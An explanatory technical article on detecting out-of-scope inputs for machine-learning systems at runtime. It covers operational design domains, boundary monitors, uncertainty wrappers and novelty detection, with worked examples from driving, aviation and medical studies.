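# Detecting out-of-scope inputs at runtime: known-boundary monitoring and novelty detection

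## What makes an input out of scope?

Detecting out-of-scope inputs at runtime means checking, while a machine-learning system is in use, whether each input is the kind its developers built and tested it for. The input may be a camera frame, an X-ray, a set of sensor readings or a typed question. The check is necessary because a model learns a pattern from examples but will return an answer for almost any input in the right format, including inputs that look nothing like those examples.

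A runtime monitor runs alongside the model and determines whether the rest of the system may use the model's answer. Engineers build these monitors in two main ways. Boundary monitoring compares named, measurable properties, such as altitude or rainfall, with limits that engineers set at design time. Novelty detection, which papers often call out-of-distribution detection, flags inputs that differ from the training data, without engineers having to specify which differences to look for.

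### What a test score covers

Developers usually measure a model's accuracy on a test set, a batch of examples kept out of training. The result is an estimate from a sample, and it holds only for the population that the sample came from. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Austrian certification company TÜV AUSTRIA, states the usual assumption that training data, test data and future data are all independent samples from one unchanging process. Accuracy on the test set is a fair guide to accuracy in use if that assumption is true, but it may mean very little otherwise.

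One example is a model that looks for scratches in the paint of metal parts at a factory that makes 80% blue parts and 20% red ones. If testers pick parts at random, a model that judges every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly will score 80%. If they test equal numbers of each colour, the same model will score 50%, and any model that scores 80% must be right on at least 60% of the red parts. A plant that paints mostly red parts could therefore buy a model that scored 80% in the random test and find that it fails on most of its parts.

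For this reason, Schweighofer and colleagues want the developer to write down how and in what setting the data arise, which technical requirements an input must meet (such as camera resolution or the permitted sizes and colours of parts), and how to draw a test sample, in enough detail that an outsider could repeat it. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that the domain is part of the performance claim, and that extending the claim beyond that domain takes new evidence.

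### Scope, operating conditions, training data and model

"Out of scope" can mean at least four things, because there are four different sets an input can fall outside.

The application scope is the set of conditions and inputs for which a system is intended and has passed its tests. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, uses the nearly equivalent term "application domain" for the inputs that developers expect in operation and mean the system to process correctly. Regulators have their own legal versions of this statement of intent.

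An operational design domain (ODD) expresses the application scope as explicit operating conditions. The term comes from automated driving. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, gives the industry definition as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system is specifically designed to function, including restrictions on environment, geography and time of day. Aviation has since adopted the term. EASA's *Concept Paper*, guidance from the European Union's aviation safety agency, separates an operational domain for the whole system from an ODD for the component that contains the model. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, list altitude range, lighting, rain, snow, fog and a geofence (a virtual fence around the permitted area) as parts of an ODD, and give daytime operation from 10 am to 2 pm as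 a sample restriction.

An ODD nearly always describes the scope only roughly. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that engineers often turn to machine learning because nobody can write a full specification of the task. An ODD can easily rule out fog, for example, but nobody has managed to write down what every pedestrian looks like.

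The training distribution is a function p(x) that gives how likely each possible input x is under the process that produced the training data. Schweighofer and colleagues use a standard definition on which x is out-of-distribution if p(x) ≤ ε for some small cut-off ε. In practice, nobody knows p(x). We have only a finite set of examples from it, and somebody has to choose ε.

Where to draw the boundary of a distribution is not obvious. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows this by brightening photographs in steps. The photographs come from CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small images in ten classes. The model's accuracy was about 94% on the originals, 80% at a brightness factor of 2, 55% at 3 and 38% at 4, but no fact about the images settles at which step they left the distribution. Researchers mostly avoid the problem by convention,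 counting the test set as in-distribution and some other set of images as out-of-distribution.

Last comes the model scope, the set of inputs on which one particular model gives correct answers. Guérin and colleagues write it as

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) },

where f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the right one. Retrain the model and this set will probably change, even if the task and the data stay the same. It is the least ambiguous of the four and also the hardest to use at runtime, since checking it directly would require the right answer, and a system that had the right answer would not need the model.

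Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish these sets using the example of a traffic-sign detector for cars on the European market. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the ODD, which covers only the inputs the developers promised the detector would handle. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the model has little to learn from if the sign appears in only a handful of training images. A third sign is in the training data, but the model never learned it because the training settings with the best overall score happened not to work for that sign. This third sign is inside the ODD but outside the model scope.

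Hodge and colleagues count both the rare sign and the unlearned one as out-of-distribution with respect to the model. Guérin and colleagues would call a mistake on the unlearned sign an in-distribution error, which is more helpful for thinking about monitors. If the training set has plenty of pictures of a sign, a detector that compares new pictures with the training set has no basis for flagging it, however badly the model handles it.

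A model can also be right about an input unlike anything in its training data, which is what people mean when they say that it generalises. And training data can include inputs outside the ODD. Dario and colleagues checked a public set of 12,212 synthetic training images of runways against the ODD for a landing aid and found that only 7,868 (about 64%) were inside it. A novelty detector trained on the full set would have treated many approaches outside the ODD as familiar.

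### How new inputs differ from old ones

Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but the right labels still apply. Formally, p(x) changes while p(y|x), the probability of each label y given the input x, stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. The correct label for a stop sign is the same in the dark. The causes they list are often mundane, such as a blurred camera, unexpectedly heavy fog, a car built for American roads and imported to Britain, or a software module that uses Celsius while the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit.

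Semantic shift occurs when inputs contain content that the model's labels do not cover. Guérin and colleagues give the example of a frog shown to a classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog". Every label the model can choose is wrong, so an input from a new class is always outside the model's scope. Under covariate shift, by contrast, the model may still perform well.

Hodge and colleagues also classify concept shift as semantic. In concept shift, p(x) stays the same but p(y|x) changes, as it would if a road authority gave an existing sign a new meaning. Because the images don't change, no detector that uses only images can detect the shift.

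In the research literature, "out-of-distribution" usually refers to new classes, and only sometimes to conditions such as fog or darkness. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, describes the appearance of new classes, called semantic shift, as the mainstream of the research and focuses on it.

Researchers further divide novelty into near and far. If CIFAR-10 is the familiar data, CIFAR-100 is near novelty because it contains small photographs in much the same style but of different kinds of object. Handwritten digits are far novelty because both the content and the look of the image differ. *OpenOOD* (2022), a common benchmark for novelty detectors, uses semantic shift alone in its near test sets and adds an obvious change of style in its far ones. Near novelty tends to be harder to detect, as *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025)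 notes. The same paper describes an even closer case, in which the familiar and novel images may show the same face with different expressions.

The near and far labels are less principled than they sound, though. For ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, the benchmark's designers could not clearly rank the new classes by meaning. According to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the split is based on how hard the images are to detect. Near novelty is therefore harder to detect on that benchmark by construction.

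### What each kind of monitor needs beforehand

To build a boundary monitor, engineers must know which conditions matter, the limit for each, and how to measure them while the system is running. Measuring them often requires extra equipment. For example, a camera image of a runway does not directly give the aircraft's position, so Dario and colleagues assume position data from a GPS-like sensor and tilt data from a motion sensor. The monitor's rules are simple and explicit, so engineers can verify and perhaps certify them, and each alarm comes with a reason, such as the aircraft being too far to the left. However, the monitor does not protect against conditions missing from the engineers' list.

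A novelty detector needs a sample of familiar data, a way to score how much an input differs from that sample, and a cut-off for the score. Nobody has to describe the novelty in advance. Poretschkin and colleagues illustrate why this is attractive with a home voice assistant addressed in an unexpected language. Conventional checks on the signal will usually find nothing wrong, and the assistant may take the words for an instruction to order a product. They add that even a closed setting offers limited protection, because a person could one day end up on a conveyor belt. An engineer could write a rule for either case after thinking of it, but can't write rules for cases that nobody has thought of.

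Developers who use novelty detection still need to define a scope. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) lists a poorly specified ODD as a hazard, partly because it limits out-of-distribution detection. If the developers never decided whether the system should work in snow, chance determines whether the training set includes snow, and therefore whether the detector flags it.

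Some monitors share features with both kinds. Dario and colleagues compute four properties of each runway image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges. They fit a curve to each property's values across the training images and flag any new image that falls in the extreme tail, for instance the outer 1%. The monitor checks named properties, as a boundary monitor does, but its limits are derived from the data. They class it as out-of-distribution monitoring.

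### Scores, thresholds and errors

Nearly all of these monitors compute a score s(x) for the input, with higher scores being more suspect, and reject the input if s(x) is greater than a threshold τ. Otherwise they accept it. In a boundary monitor, the score can be the measured wind speed and τ the maximum permitted speed. In a novelty detector, the score might be the distance from x to the most similar training example. After a rejection, the system switches to its fallback, which may be to abstain, stop or hand over to a person.

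A monitor can err in two ways. A false alarm is an alarm on an input that it should have accepted, and a miss is no alarm on an input that it should have flagged. Here are invented counts for a detector facing 1,100 inputs:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel input | 90 | 10 (misses) | 100 |
| Familiar input | 50 (false alarms) | 950 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is 10 out of 100, or 10%, and the false alarm rate is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. Of the 140 alarms, 90 are genuine. If only one novel input arrived in service for every 1,000 familiar ones, a detector with the same error rates would raise 5,000 false alarms on 100,000 familiar inputs and 90 genuine alarms on the 100 novel ones. Fewer than one alarm in fifty would then be genuine.

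Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. In the runway example, if each of the four limits cuts off 1% of the training images, the detector will flag between 1% and 4% of ordinary images, depending on how much the four sets of cut-off images overlap. Either error rate means little without the other. Hodge and colleagues advise engineers to specify both, as a false alarm rate of X% at a detection rate of Y%, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector".

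Research papers more often report the AUROC, which compares detectors without fixing a threshold. The AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random novel input higher than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If four familiar inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 6 and three novel inputs score 4, 5 and 7, there are twelve pairs of one novel and one familiar input. The novel input scores higher in ten of them, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83.

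The AUROC is computed without a threshold, so it cannot show whether the threshold in use is any good. It also doesn't depend on how rare novel inputs are, so it would be identical in the two scenarios above. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) documents this threshold problem in a fake-news classifier, where the AUROC measures how well the model ranks fake articles above real ones. On topics missing from the training data, the AUROC stayed high, but the classifier's decisions at its existing threshold became unusable. Fixing the threshold would have required labelled articles on the new topics, which a real deployment would not have.

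Which inputs the monitor should flag depends on which of the four sets serves as the standard. Guérin and colleagues show a picture of a cat at brightness factor 4, which the model still labels "cat". Flagging it is correct if the standard is the training distribution, but a false alarm if the standard is the model scope. They also show an ordinary, unaltered picture of a frog that the model gets wrong. Accepting it is correct by the training-distribution standard, but a miss by the model-scope standard. Guérin and colleagues argue that safety monitors should meet the model-scope standard because wrong answers cause the harm, and their experiments found that excellent results on the training-distribution standard can give a false impression of safety.

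## How are known boundaries set and checked?

To build a boundary monitor, engineers list the conditions that matter and find a signal for each one. They then measure where the model's performance drops below the requirement and set a limit somewhat short of that point. In operation, the monitor only reads the signals and compares them with the limits, which takes a few lines of code. The earlier steps are harder, and most of the method's weaknesses come from them.

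### Listing the conditions

Developers of automated driving systems can start from ISO 34503, a 2023 international standard that provides a taxonomy, or tree of headings, for describing where and when a system may operate. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) describes its three main branches. Scenery covers fixed things such as junctions and the drivable area. Environmental conditions include wind, rain and particles in the air. Dynamic elements are things that move, such as other road users. The headings divide until they reach something measurable. For example, the drivable area heading contains lane specification, which contains lane width.

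Most ODDs are written in ordinary prose, which a computer can't check. Skoglund and colleagues write theirs as code in Pkl, a configuration language from Apple. In their example, a lane must be between 2.7 and 3.2 metres wide, and the program rejects any other value. The direction of travel has no default, so an engineer who forgets to choose between left-hand and right-hand traffic gets an error message.

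A restrictive ODD allows only the conditions it lists, while a permissive one allows anything it doesn't exclude. If a restrictive ODD lists the permitted weather as "clear, overcast, light rain", hail is out of scope. Under a permissive ODD, hail is in scope until someone excludes it. The restrictive version is the safer default, but it only helps with new values under an existing heading. If the ODD has no heading for smoke, the monitor can't check for it.

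Engineers also can't tell from a taxonomy which of its headings matter for their system. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) derive the list of relevant conditions from hazards, using a self-parking car as an example. They begin with the abilities the car needs, such as detecting an obstacle, and note which kinds of condition each ability depends on. Then they take a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian who was hidden behind an object, and trace its possible causes backwards through a fault tree, a diagram of which events can combine to produce the hazard. They use each event to identify relevant conditions. Detecting the pedestrian depends on rain, fog, snow, lighting, the angle of the sun, the car's speed and the curve of the road. Braking in time depends on speed and on whether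 the surface is wet, snowy or covered in sand or gravel.

Engineers then give each condition a unit and a set of ranges. Light is measured in lux, rain in centimetres per hour, and fog in metres of visibility, with five grades of fog from 1,610 metres or more down to less than 60. Setting these ranges is tedious, but it makes engineers replace vague terms like "bad weather" with quantities that an instrument could measure.

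### Finding a signal for each condition

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance write each limit as a comparison between an attribute and a fixed value, such as speed ≤ 60 km/h. At runtime, a function I(attribute, time, place) must supply the attribute's current value. The speedometer gives the speed, a satellite position and a map give the location, and a clock gives the time of day.

Many entries in a driving ODD have no such instrument. No standard sensor detects that lane markings have worn away, that a sign is hard to read, or that temporary markings contradict the permanent ones. Engineers could train a separate recogniser for each, but that would take a lot of labelled data, and they would have to repeat the work for each new entry. Maps help with permanent features but much less with rare or changing ones.

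A vision-language model might fill the gap, since it can answer questions about an image without training for the task. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, May 2026), a Volkswagen-led study, tested four such models as "ODD sensors". The researchers combined part of the ISO 34503 taxonomy with concepts from their own development work, for a total of 232 concepts: 96 for scenery, 55 for road markings, 42 for "trigger conditions" such as reduced legibility of signs, 27 for traffic signs and 12 for weather. They collected ten images of each concept, 2,320 in all, and labelled each image only with its most prominent concept.

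The score was recall, the share of images for which the model named the right concept:

| Category | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick | Molmo-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markings | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Scenery | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Signs | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Trigger conditions | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| All categories | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

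Small differences in the table mean little. The weather row is based on 120 images, so Maverick's lead over GPT-4o there is about six images. The instructions given to the models mattered more. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a plain list of all 232 concepts, its recall was 0.40. It rose to 0.73 when they split the task among five "experts", one per category, and told each to reason through defined criteria before answering. That version used about 24,000 tokens of instructions per image and submitted each image five times, which is a lot of processing for a moving car. The researchers also chose the best instructions using the same images as the final comparison, so the scores are probably slightly too high.

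The classification test does not measure false alarms. Each image has only one label, so the researchers could not tell whether any other concept a model named was present. A model that named all 232 concepts for every image would have had perfect recall but been useless as a monitor.

Ünal and colleagues measured false reports in a separate test on Mapillary Vistas, a public street-scene dataset, which also required the models to locate each element in the image. GPT-4o's precision was 0.82, meaning that 82% of the elements it reported were really there, and its recall was 0.92, meaning that it found 92% of the elements present. Gemini had higher recall (0.98) but lower precision (0.71). These results are better mainly because the task was easier. Mapillary's categories are fewer and broader, such as roads, buildings and standard signs, which are common in training data.

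The researchers conclude that a recall of 0.73 is too low for a model to serve on its own as an on-board ODD sensor. They see more promise in offline work, such as auditing a route before anyone drives it, where a person can catch some of the misses. That seems right for these models, but all four date from 2024 or 2025, so the study doesn't show how well current ones would do.

### Finding where performance becomes unacceptable

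Once a condition has a signal, someone has to set a threshold for it. That threshold marks part of the application boundary, the edge of what Poretschkin and colleagues call the application domain. Their catalogue has separate risk areas for reliability in standard cases, robustness and intercepting errors. The separation is useful here because good results in ordinary conditions do not show where the boundary should be. To find it, engineers have to worsen conditions until the model no longer meets the requirement.

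*Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) gives a seven-step procedure for building a monitor. Engineers identify what could degrade the input and how to simulate it, create degraded copies of a clean dataset, and measure the model's performance on each copy. They then label each copy by how safe that performance would be, prepare the labelled images as training data, train a monitor on them, and test it.

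Their example is a classifier for German speed-limit signs that was 98% accurate on 4,110 clean images. They simulated haze by mixing each pixel x with a haze colour C,

x′ = (1 − h)x + hC,

so that h = 0 leaves the image alone and h = 1 replaces it with solid colour. They simulated blur by averaging each pixel with its neighbours. With five strengths of each, including zero, there were 25 combinations and 102,750 images. After looking at the results they reduced the strongest settings, because some of the images were unrealistic.

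The researchers assumed that the car could drive normally if the classifier was at least 70% accurate, would need a lower top speed if accuracy was between 40% and 70%, and should end autonomous driving below 40%. Of the 25 degraded sets, 15 fell in the normal range, 7 in the middle range and 3 in the lowest. These cut-offs only illustrate the method. A real manufacturer would have trouble defending normal operation for a system that misreads three signs in ten, and would have to set its limits by analysing what a misread sign can cause.

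Vardal and colleagues then trained a second neural network to predict which of the three ranges a single image belonged to. It was right 92% of the time. A monitor that always answered "normal" would have been right 60% of the time, since 15 of the 25 equally large sets had that label. The test was also fairly easy. All 25 sets contained the same photographs, and the researchers shuffled the images before splitting them for training and testing, so the network had already trained on most of the test photographs at other strengths of haze and blur. The experiment shows that a network can recognise simulated degradation of a kind it trained on, but not how the monitor would perform in real fog, which is rarely uniform across an image.

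#### Learning the conditions from data

Engineers can use ordinary driving data, rather than deliberately degraded images, to find the conditions under which a model tends to fail. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) use this approach in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* to produce rules people can read. They ran a standard object detector on images from BDD100K, a public collection of driving scenes, and recorded whether it missed anything. For each image they also had eight conditions: the weather, the type of scene, the time of day, and five measures of image quality such as brightness and contrast.

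Their algorithm sorts images with similar conditions into groups and picks a typical set of conditions p for each group. Membership is fuzzy, which means that it comes in degrees. An image with conditions o belongs to a group to the degree

μ(o) = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖² / σ²),

where σ describes how spread out the group is. Membership is 1 for the typical case and falls to one half at a distance of σ. Each group has a rule of the form "if the conditions resemble p, expect the detector to be reliable" (or unreliable).

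From 6,127 training images, the algorithm formed ten groups, two of which predicted unreliable detection. One was a clear night on a city street with very low brightness and contrast, and the other was an overcast day on a city street with certain values of the same measures. Salvi and colleagues used the result to write an ODD in the style of ISO 34503 that lists permitted conditions and two exclusions. The aim is an ODD that an engineer can read quickly and challenge. For example, an engineer might ask why the list permits snow but not rain or fog. The reason is probably that no reliable group had a rainy or foggy image as its typical case. The researchers warn that a single typical case may not represent its group well.

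The fuzzy rules did poorly as a runtime monitor. Salvi and colleagues tested them on new images from inside the learned ODD and compared them with several other monitors. The detector missed something in about 41% of the images, and the fuzzy monitor raised an alarm on only about 4% of those. Its safety gain was the lowest of all the monitors tested, including one that raised alarms at random, and was zero for misses that could have led to a collision with a stopped car. The abstract reports that the fuzzy monitor increased safety more than rival monitors while maintaining availability, but these results do not support the safety claim.

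The fuzzy monitor raised the fewest needless alarms, on 1.4% of images compared with 24% for the random monitor. But a monitor that rarely raises an alarm will always do well on that measure. The comparison is also rough, because the share of images with an error varies from 40% to 47% in the reported figures when it should be the same for every monitor, and because the test included only about a dozen dangerous misses. The study does support using such rules at design time to suggest conditions that an engineer should investigate.

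#### Adding a margin

The limit should be stricter than the point at which performance becomes unacceptable, partly because the system needs time to react and the signal may be wrong. For example, if a drone must stay inside a geofence, its measured position may be off by 5 metres, and it needs 30 metres to stop, the monitor should raise an alarm 35 metres before the fence.

Another reason to leave a margin when setting a limit is that test results depend partly on chance. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a stop-sign recogniser that may miss at most 0.2% of stop signs without a warning. On 100,000 test images, 0.2% is 200 misses. But for the developer to be 99.99% confident that the true rate is below 0.2%, there must be fewer than 149 misses. The same applies to any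 limit based on a test. If the model only just passed at a visibility of 80 metres, 80 metres is a bad limit, because the model might have failed a second test.

### The uncertainty wrapper

A plain boundary monitor reports only whether an input is in or out of scope, but some conditions within the scope are better for the model than others. Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, developed a more informative version called an uncertainty wrapper. It is software around the model that leaves the model's answer unchanged and adds an upper bound on the chance that the answer is wrong. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) introduced it, with traffic-sign recognition as the example.

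The wrapper distinguishes three sources of error: the mistakes that even a good model makes in good conditions, poor input such as an image taken in heavy rain, and use of the model somewhere it was never meant to run. Working outside the model lets the wrapper use signals that would not help to recognise a sign. Kläs and Sembach point out that low image quality, for example, is a reason to trust the answer less, even though it doesn't reveal what is in the image.

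The wrapper tests scope with a list of yes-or-no checks, such as whether the GPS position is in Germany and whether the speed is at most 200 km/h. Each check gives 1 or 0, and the wrapper multiplies these values, so p_scope is 1 if every check passes and 0 if any fails.

For input quality, it uses a decision tree, a series of questions such as "is there more than 5 mm of rain per hour?" that sorts inputs into groups with similar error rates. The developers run the model on test data that they did not use for training, count how often it is right in each group, and take a cautious lower bound p_quality on that rate. The combined rule is

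u = 1 − (p_scope − ε) × p_quality,

where u is the bound on the chance of error and ε is a correction for scope conditions that nobody checks.

Kläs and Jöckel, in *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, an undated poster, work through three cases in which the model reports a 50 km/h speed limit. The confidence level is 99.99%, and the target scope is Germany. Leaving ε at zero, the rule gives:

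| Position | Rain | p_scope | p_quality | Bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 0 mm/h | 0 | not needed | 100% |
| Germany | 0 mm/h | 1 | 0.998 | 0.2% |
| Germany | 7 mm/h | 1 | 0.983 | 1.7% |

The 100% for New York is an assumption, and a German sign recogniser might well read some American signs correctly. The wrapper uses the worst case because there is no test evidence for any lower figure. Kläs and colleagues explain that there are infinitely many inputs outside the scope, and nobody can draw a representative test sample from them.

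The rain figures, by contrast, come from counting and require a lot of data. Kläs and Sembach suggest using a standard formula, the Wilson interval, for the cautious lower bound. Under that formula, a bound of 0.2% at 99.99% confidence requires about 6,900 test cases with no errors for each group in the tree. Developers who want to distinguish dry from wet, day from night and clean lenses from dirty ones will need eight groups.

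The test data must also reflect the conditions that the car will meet. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) began with 1,307 series of images, each taken as a car approached a sign, with no record of the weather. They combined historical data from the German weather service with street locations from OpenStreetMap to generate 2.7 million realistic situations, and added nine kinds of defect to the images to match, including rain, darkness, a steamed-up lens and dirt on the sign. For training, they used each defect at low, medium and high intensity. For calibration and testing, they drew situations at random so that each condition would appear about as often as it does on the road. Using the training mixture to set the bounds would have given heavy rain far too much weight.

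In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) applied the method outside driving, to models that identify types of blood cell from measurements of individual cells. For the quality part, they used features such as how densely other cells from the same sample cluster around the cell being identified. They left out the scope part because all 100 samples came from the intended scope. However, the donors were all healthy, and a hospital would mostly use such a model on people who are not, so a scope check would matter in practice. They suggest basing one on the normal range of the measurements, or on the patient's age and sex.

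#### What an unnoticed exit costs

A car can be in Germany and under 200 km/h and still be out of scope in a way that no check covers. Kläs and Sembach say that p_scope is therefore too high, and that the correction ε has to come from expert opinion because it can't be estimated from a test set. The 99.99% confidence applies only to the quality part of the rule. If experts put ε at 0.05%, the bound for dry weather in Germany rises from 0.2% to about 0.25%.

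The same problem affects the test that a model has to pass before anyone uses it. Kläs and colleagues write the overall chance of a dangerous failure as

p ≤ p_test × (1 − p_out) + p_out,

where p_test is the upper bound from testing inside the scope and p_out is the chance of being outside it. With a target of 0.2% and a p_out of 0.05%, the model must achieve about 0.15% in testing. And if p_out reaches 0.2%, even a perfect model can't meet the target. At that point the only remedies are to keep the system inside its scope more reliably or to notice when it leaves, so that the system can warn that the answer may be wrong. Kläs and colleagues also let p_out grow over time, since road signs and streets change after the developers have finished testing.

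### Where boundary monitoring fails

#### Sensor error

A boundary check depends on the accuracy of its signal. If a rain sensor reads 4 mm/h when the true rate is 7 mm/h, the wrapper will look up the wrong group and report too low a bound. Developers can account for this kind of error by calibrating with readings from the sensor that the car will use. If they calibrate with weather records instead, as researchers often must, they need to add realistic sensor noise or allow a wider margin.

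Some signals come from other machine-learning models. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) mentions a neural network trained to detect rain as an alternative to a rain sensor. Such a network also has a limited scope, and if it uses the same camera as the main model, a dirty lens can impair both. A separate instrument avoids that shared failure. A missing or implausible reading should count as a failed check because it provides no evidence that the condition holds.

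#### Conditions that no sensor measures

Kläs and Sembach define the scope of their sign recogniser as German public roads, speeds up to 200 km/h and a roadworthy passenger car. In their example, GPS checks the location and the speedometer checks the speed, but nothing checks that the car is roadworthy. ODDs commonly contain conditions that were easy to write down but that no onboard instrument can confirm.

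Sometimes an organisation can enforce the condition instead, for example through regular inspections. Sometimes there is a usable proxy, such as wiper speed for rain. Vardal and colleagues' monitor doesn't need to determine whether fog, spray or grease has blurred the image, because it judges only their combined effect on the picture. This makes its alarms less helpful, since an operator can learn what is wrong from "visibility below 60 metres" but not from "this image resembles ones on which the model did badly".

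#### Combinations of permitted values

A model may handle haze alone or blur alone but fail when both occur together. If each limit was set by testing one condition while the others were ideal, an input can pass every check even though the model fails on it.

The remedy is to test factors in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With five strengths per factor, two factors give 25 combinations and ten give almost 9.8 million, each of which would need its own set of test images. Engineers therefore have to choose which combinations to test, using hazard analysis or knowledge of which conditions tend to occur together.

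They can then write joint limits. Salvi and colleagues, for example, exclude low brightness and contrast only for city streets on clear nights. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use a decision tree to learn joint limits from simulated parking runs. Their published example shows why a person should read the output. One rule puts any speed above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD under certain conditions of light, fog and sun. The next puts speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it under the same conditions, as long as the rain is light enough. Taken literally, the two rules contradict each other. If the first was meant to cover only speeds up to 56.64 km/h, the car may drive at 60 km/h but not at 50. An engineer would not choose such limits deliberately, and they most likely reflect quirks in the simulated runs. The rules are readable, so a reviewer can easily find the problem.

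#### Sharp cut-offs

Performance usually declines gradually, but a limit is a single number. Gerber and colleagues use the example of a pedestrian detector whose error rate depends on distance. If the decision tree has a split at 15 metres, pedestrians at 14.9 and 15.1 metres can get very different error estimates, although the detector is about equally likely to detect them. Each estimate is statistically correct as an average over its whole group, but misleading near the split. If the measured distance fluctuates between 14.9 and 15.1 metres, an alarm that depends on it will switch on and off.

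Gerber and colleagues tried five replacements for the single tree, using simulated street scenes. One was a random forest, which averages many slightly different trees. The other four let an input go down several branches at once. In one of their examples, a pedestrian at 8.76 metres counts half towards the "near" branch and half towards the "middle" one, and the final estimate is a weighted average. All five made the estimates smoother, but some aspects of accuracy improved while others got worse. The random forest looked best on accuracy. All five were also slower to run and harder to interpret. An engineer can explain a single tree's estimate by following one path, but in a fuzzy tree eight levels deep, where an input can follow many paths, the explanation may involve up to 256 end points.

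Engineers can reduce flickering alarms by using one limit to raise the alarm and a stricter one to clear it, or, as Vardal and colleagues suggest, by requiring several risky inputs before giving a warning. The stricter limit makes the alarm slower to clear, while waiting for several inputs delays the warning. A delayed warning is acceptable for a camera that takes many images of the same sign, but much less so for a system that makes one decision and acts on it.

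#### Conditions that nobody listed

The most serious limit of a known-boundary monitor is that it can't check a condition that isn't on its list. Kläs and colleagues mention that Germany might change the design of its stop signs. The GPS position would still be in Germany, and the speed and rainfall would be within their limits, so every check would pass even though the model had never seen the new design.

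Hazard analysis adds conditions to the list, and field reports add ones that have already caused trouble. The correction ε allows for missing conditions but doesn't identify them or detect when they occur. None of these can raise an alarm the first time an unforeseen condition appears. To do that, the monitor needs to compare the input itself with the data the developers used. The scope check in Groß and colleagues' wrapper can use either fixed limits or a measure of how similar the current data are to the development data. Jöckel and colleagues likewise list out-of-distribution scores among the possible scope checks for blood samples.

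## How does a novelty detector judge a single input?

Novelty detectors differ in what developers store from the training data and in whether the detector measures the raw input, the model's internal activations or the model's output. In many papers, familiar inputs get higher scores, but reversing this convention only changes whether the detector flags scores above or below the threshold.

### Measuring the input

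#### Simple properties

The simplest detectors check an image's overall properties. For example, Dario and colleagues' runway monitor, which they based on *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025), checks brightness, saturation, entropy and edges. They fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, to each property. This gives a lower and an upper limit for each property, so the detector has to store only eight numbers.

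Entropy is the least familiar of the four. If p_i is the share of pixels at brightness level i, then

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i.

An image that is half black and half white has an entropy of 1 bit, while one that uses 256 brightness levels equally has 8 bits. Fog narrows the range of brightness levels, which lowers the entropy.

The detector is fast and each alarm comes with a reason, but the four image properties it measures hardly depend on what is in the picture. For example, turning a runway photograph upside down changes none of them. Like a boundary monitor with a separate limit for each variable, the detector also misses unusual combinations of values that are each normal on their own. To detect new content, Dario and colleagues recommend methods complex enough to interpret the image.

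#### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The first compresses an image into a short code, and the second rebuilds the image from the code. Developers train the pair on familiar images until the copies are close to the originals. The code has to be short because, with a long enough code, the pair could learn to copy any image, including novel ones.

Developers store only the two trained networks. For a new image x with n pixels and a rebuilt copy x̂, the usual score is the mean squared error,

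s(x) = (1/n) Σ (x_i − x̂_i)².

Suppose an image has four pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. If the copy is 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2, the score is 0.005. If the copy is 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the score is 0.16. A high score means the compression learned from familiar images works poorly on this one. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021) counts it as an advantage that such a detector doesn't need access to the internals of the model it protects.

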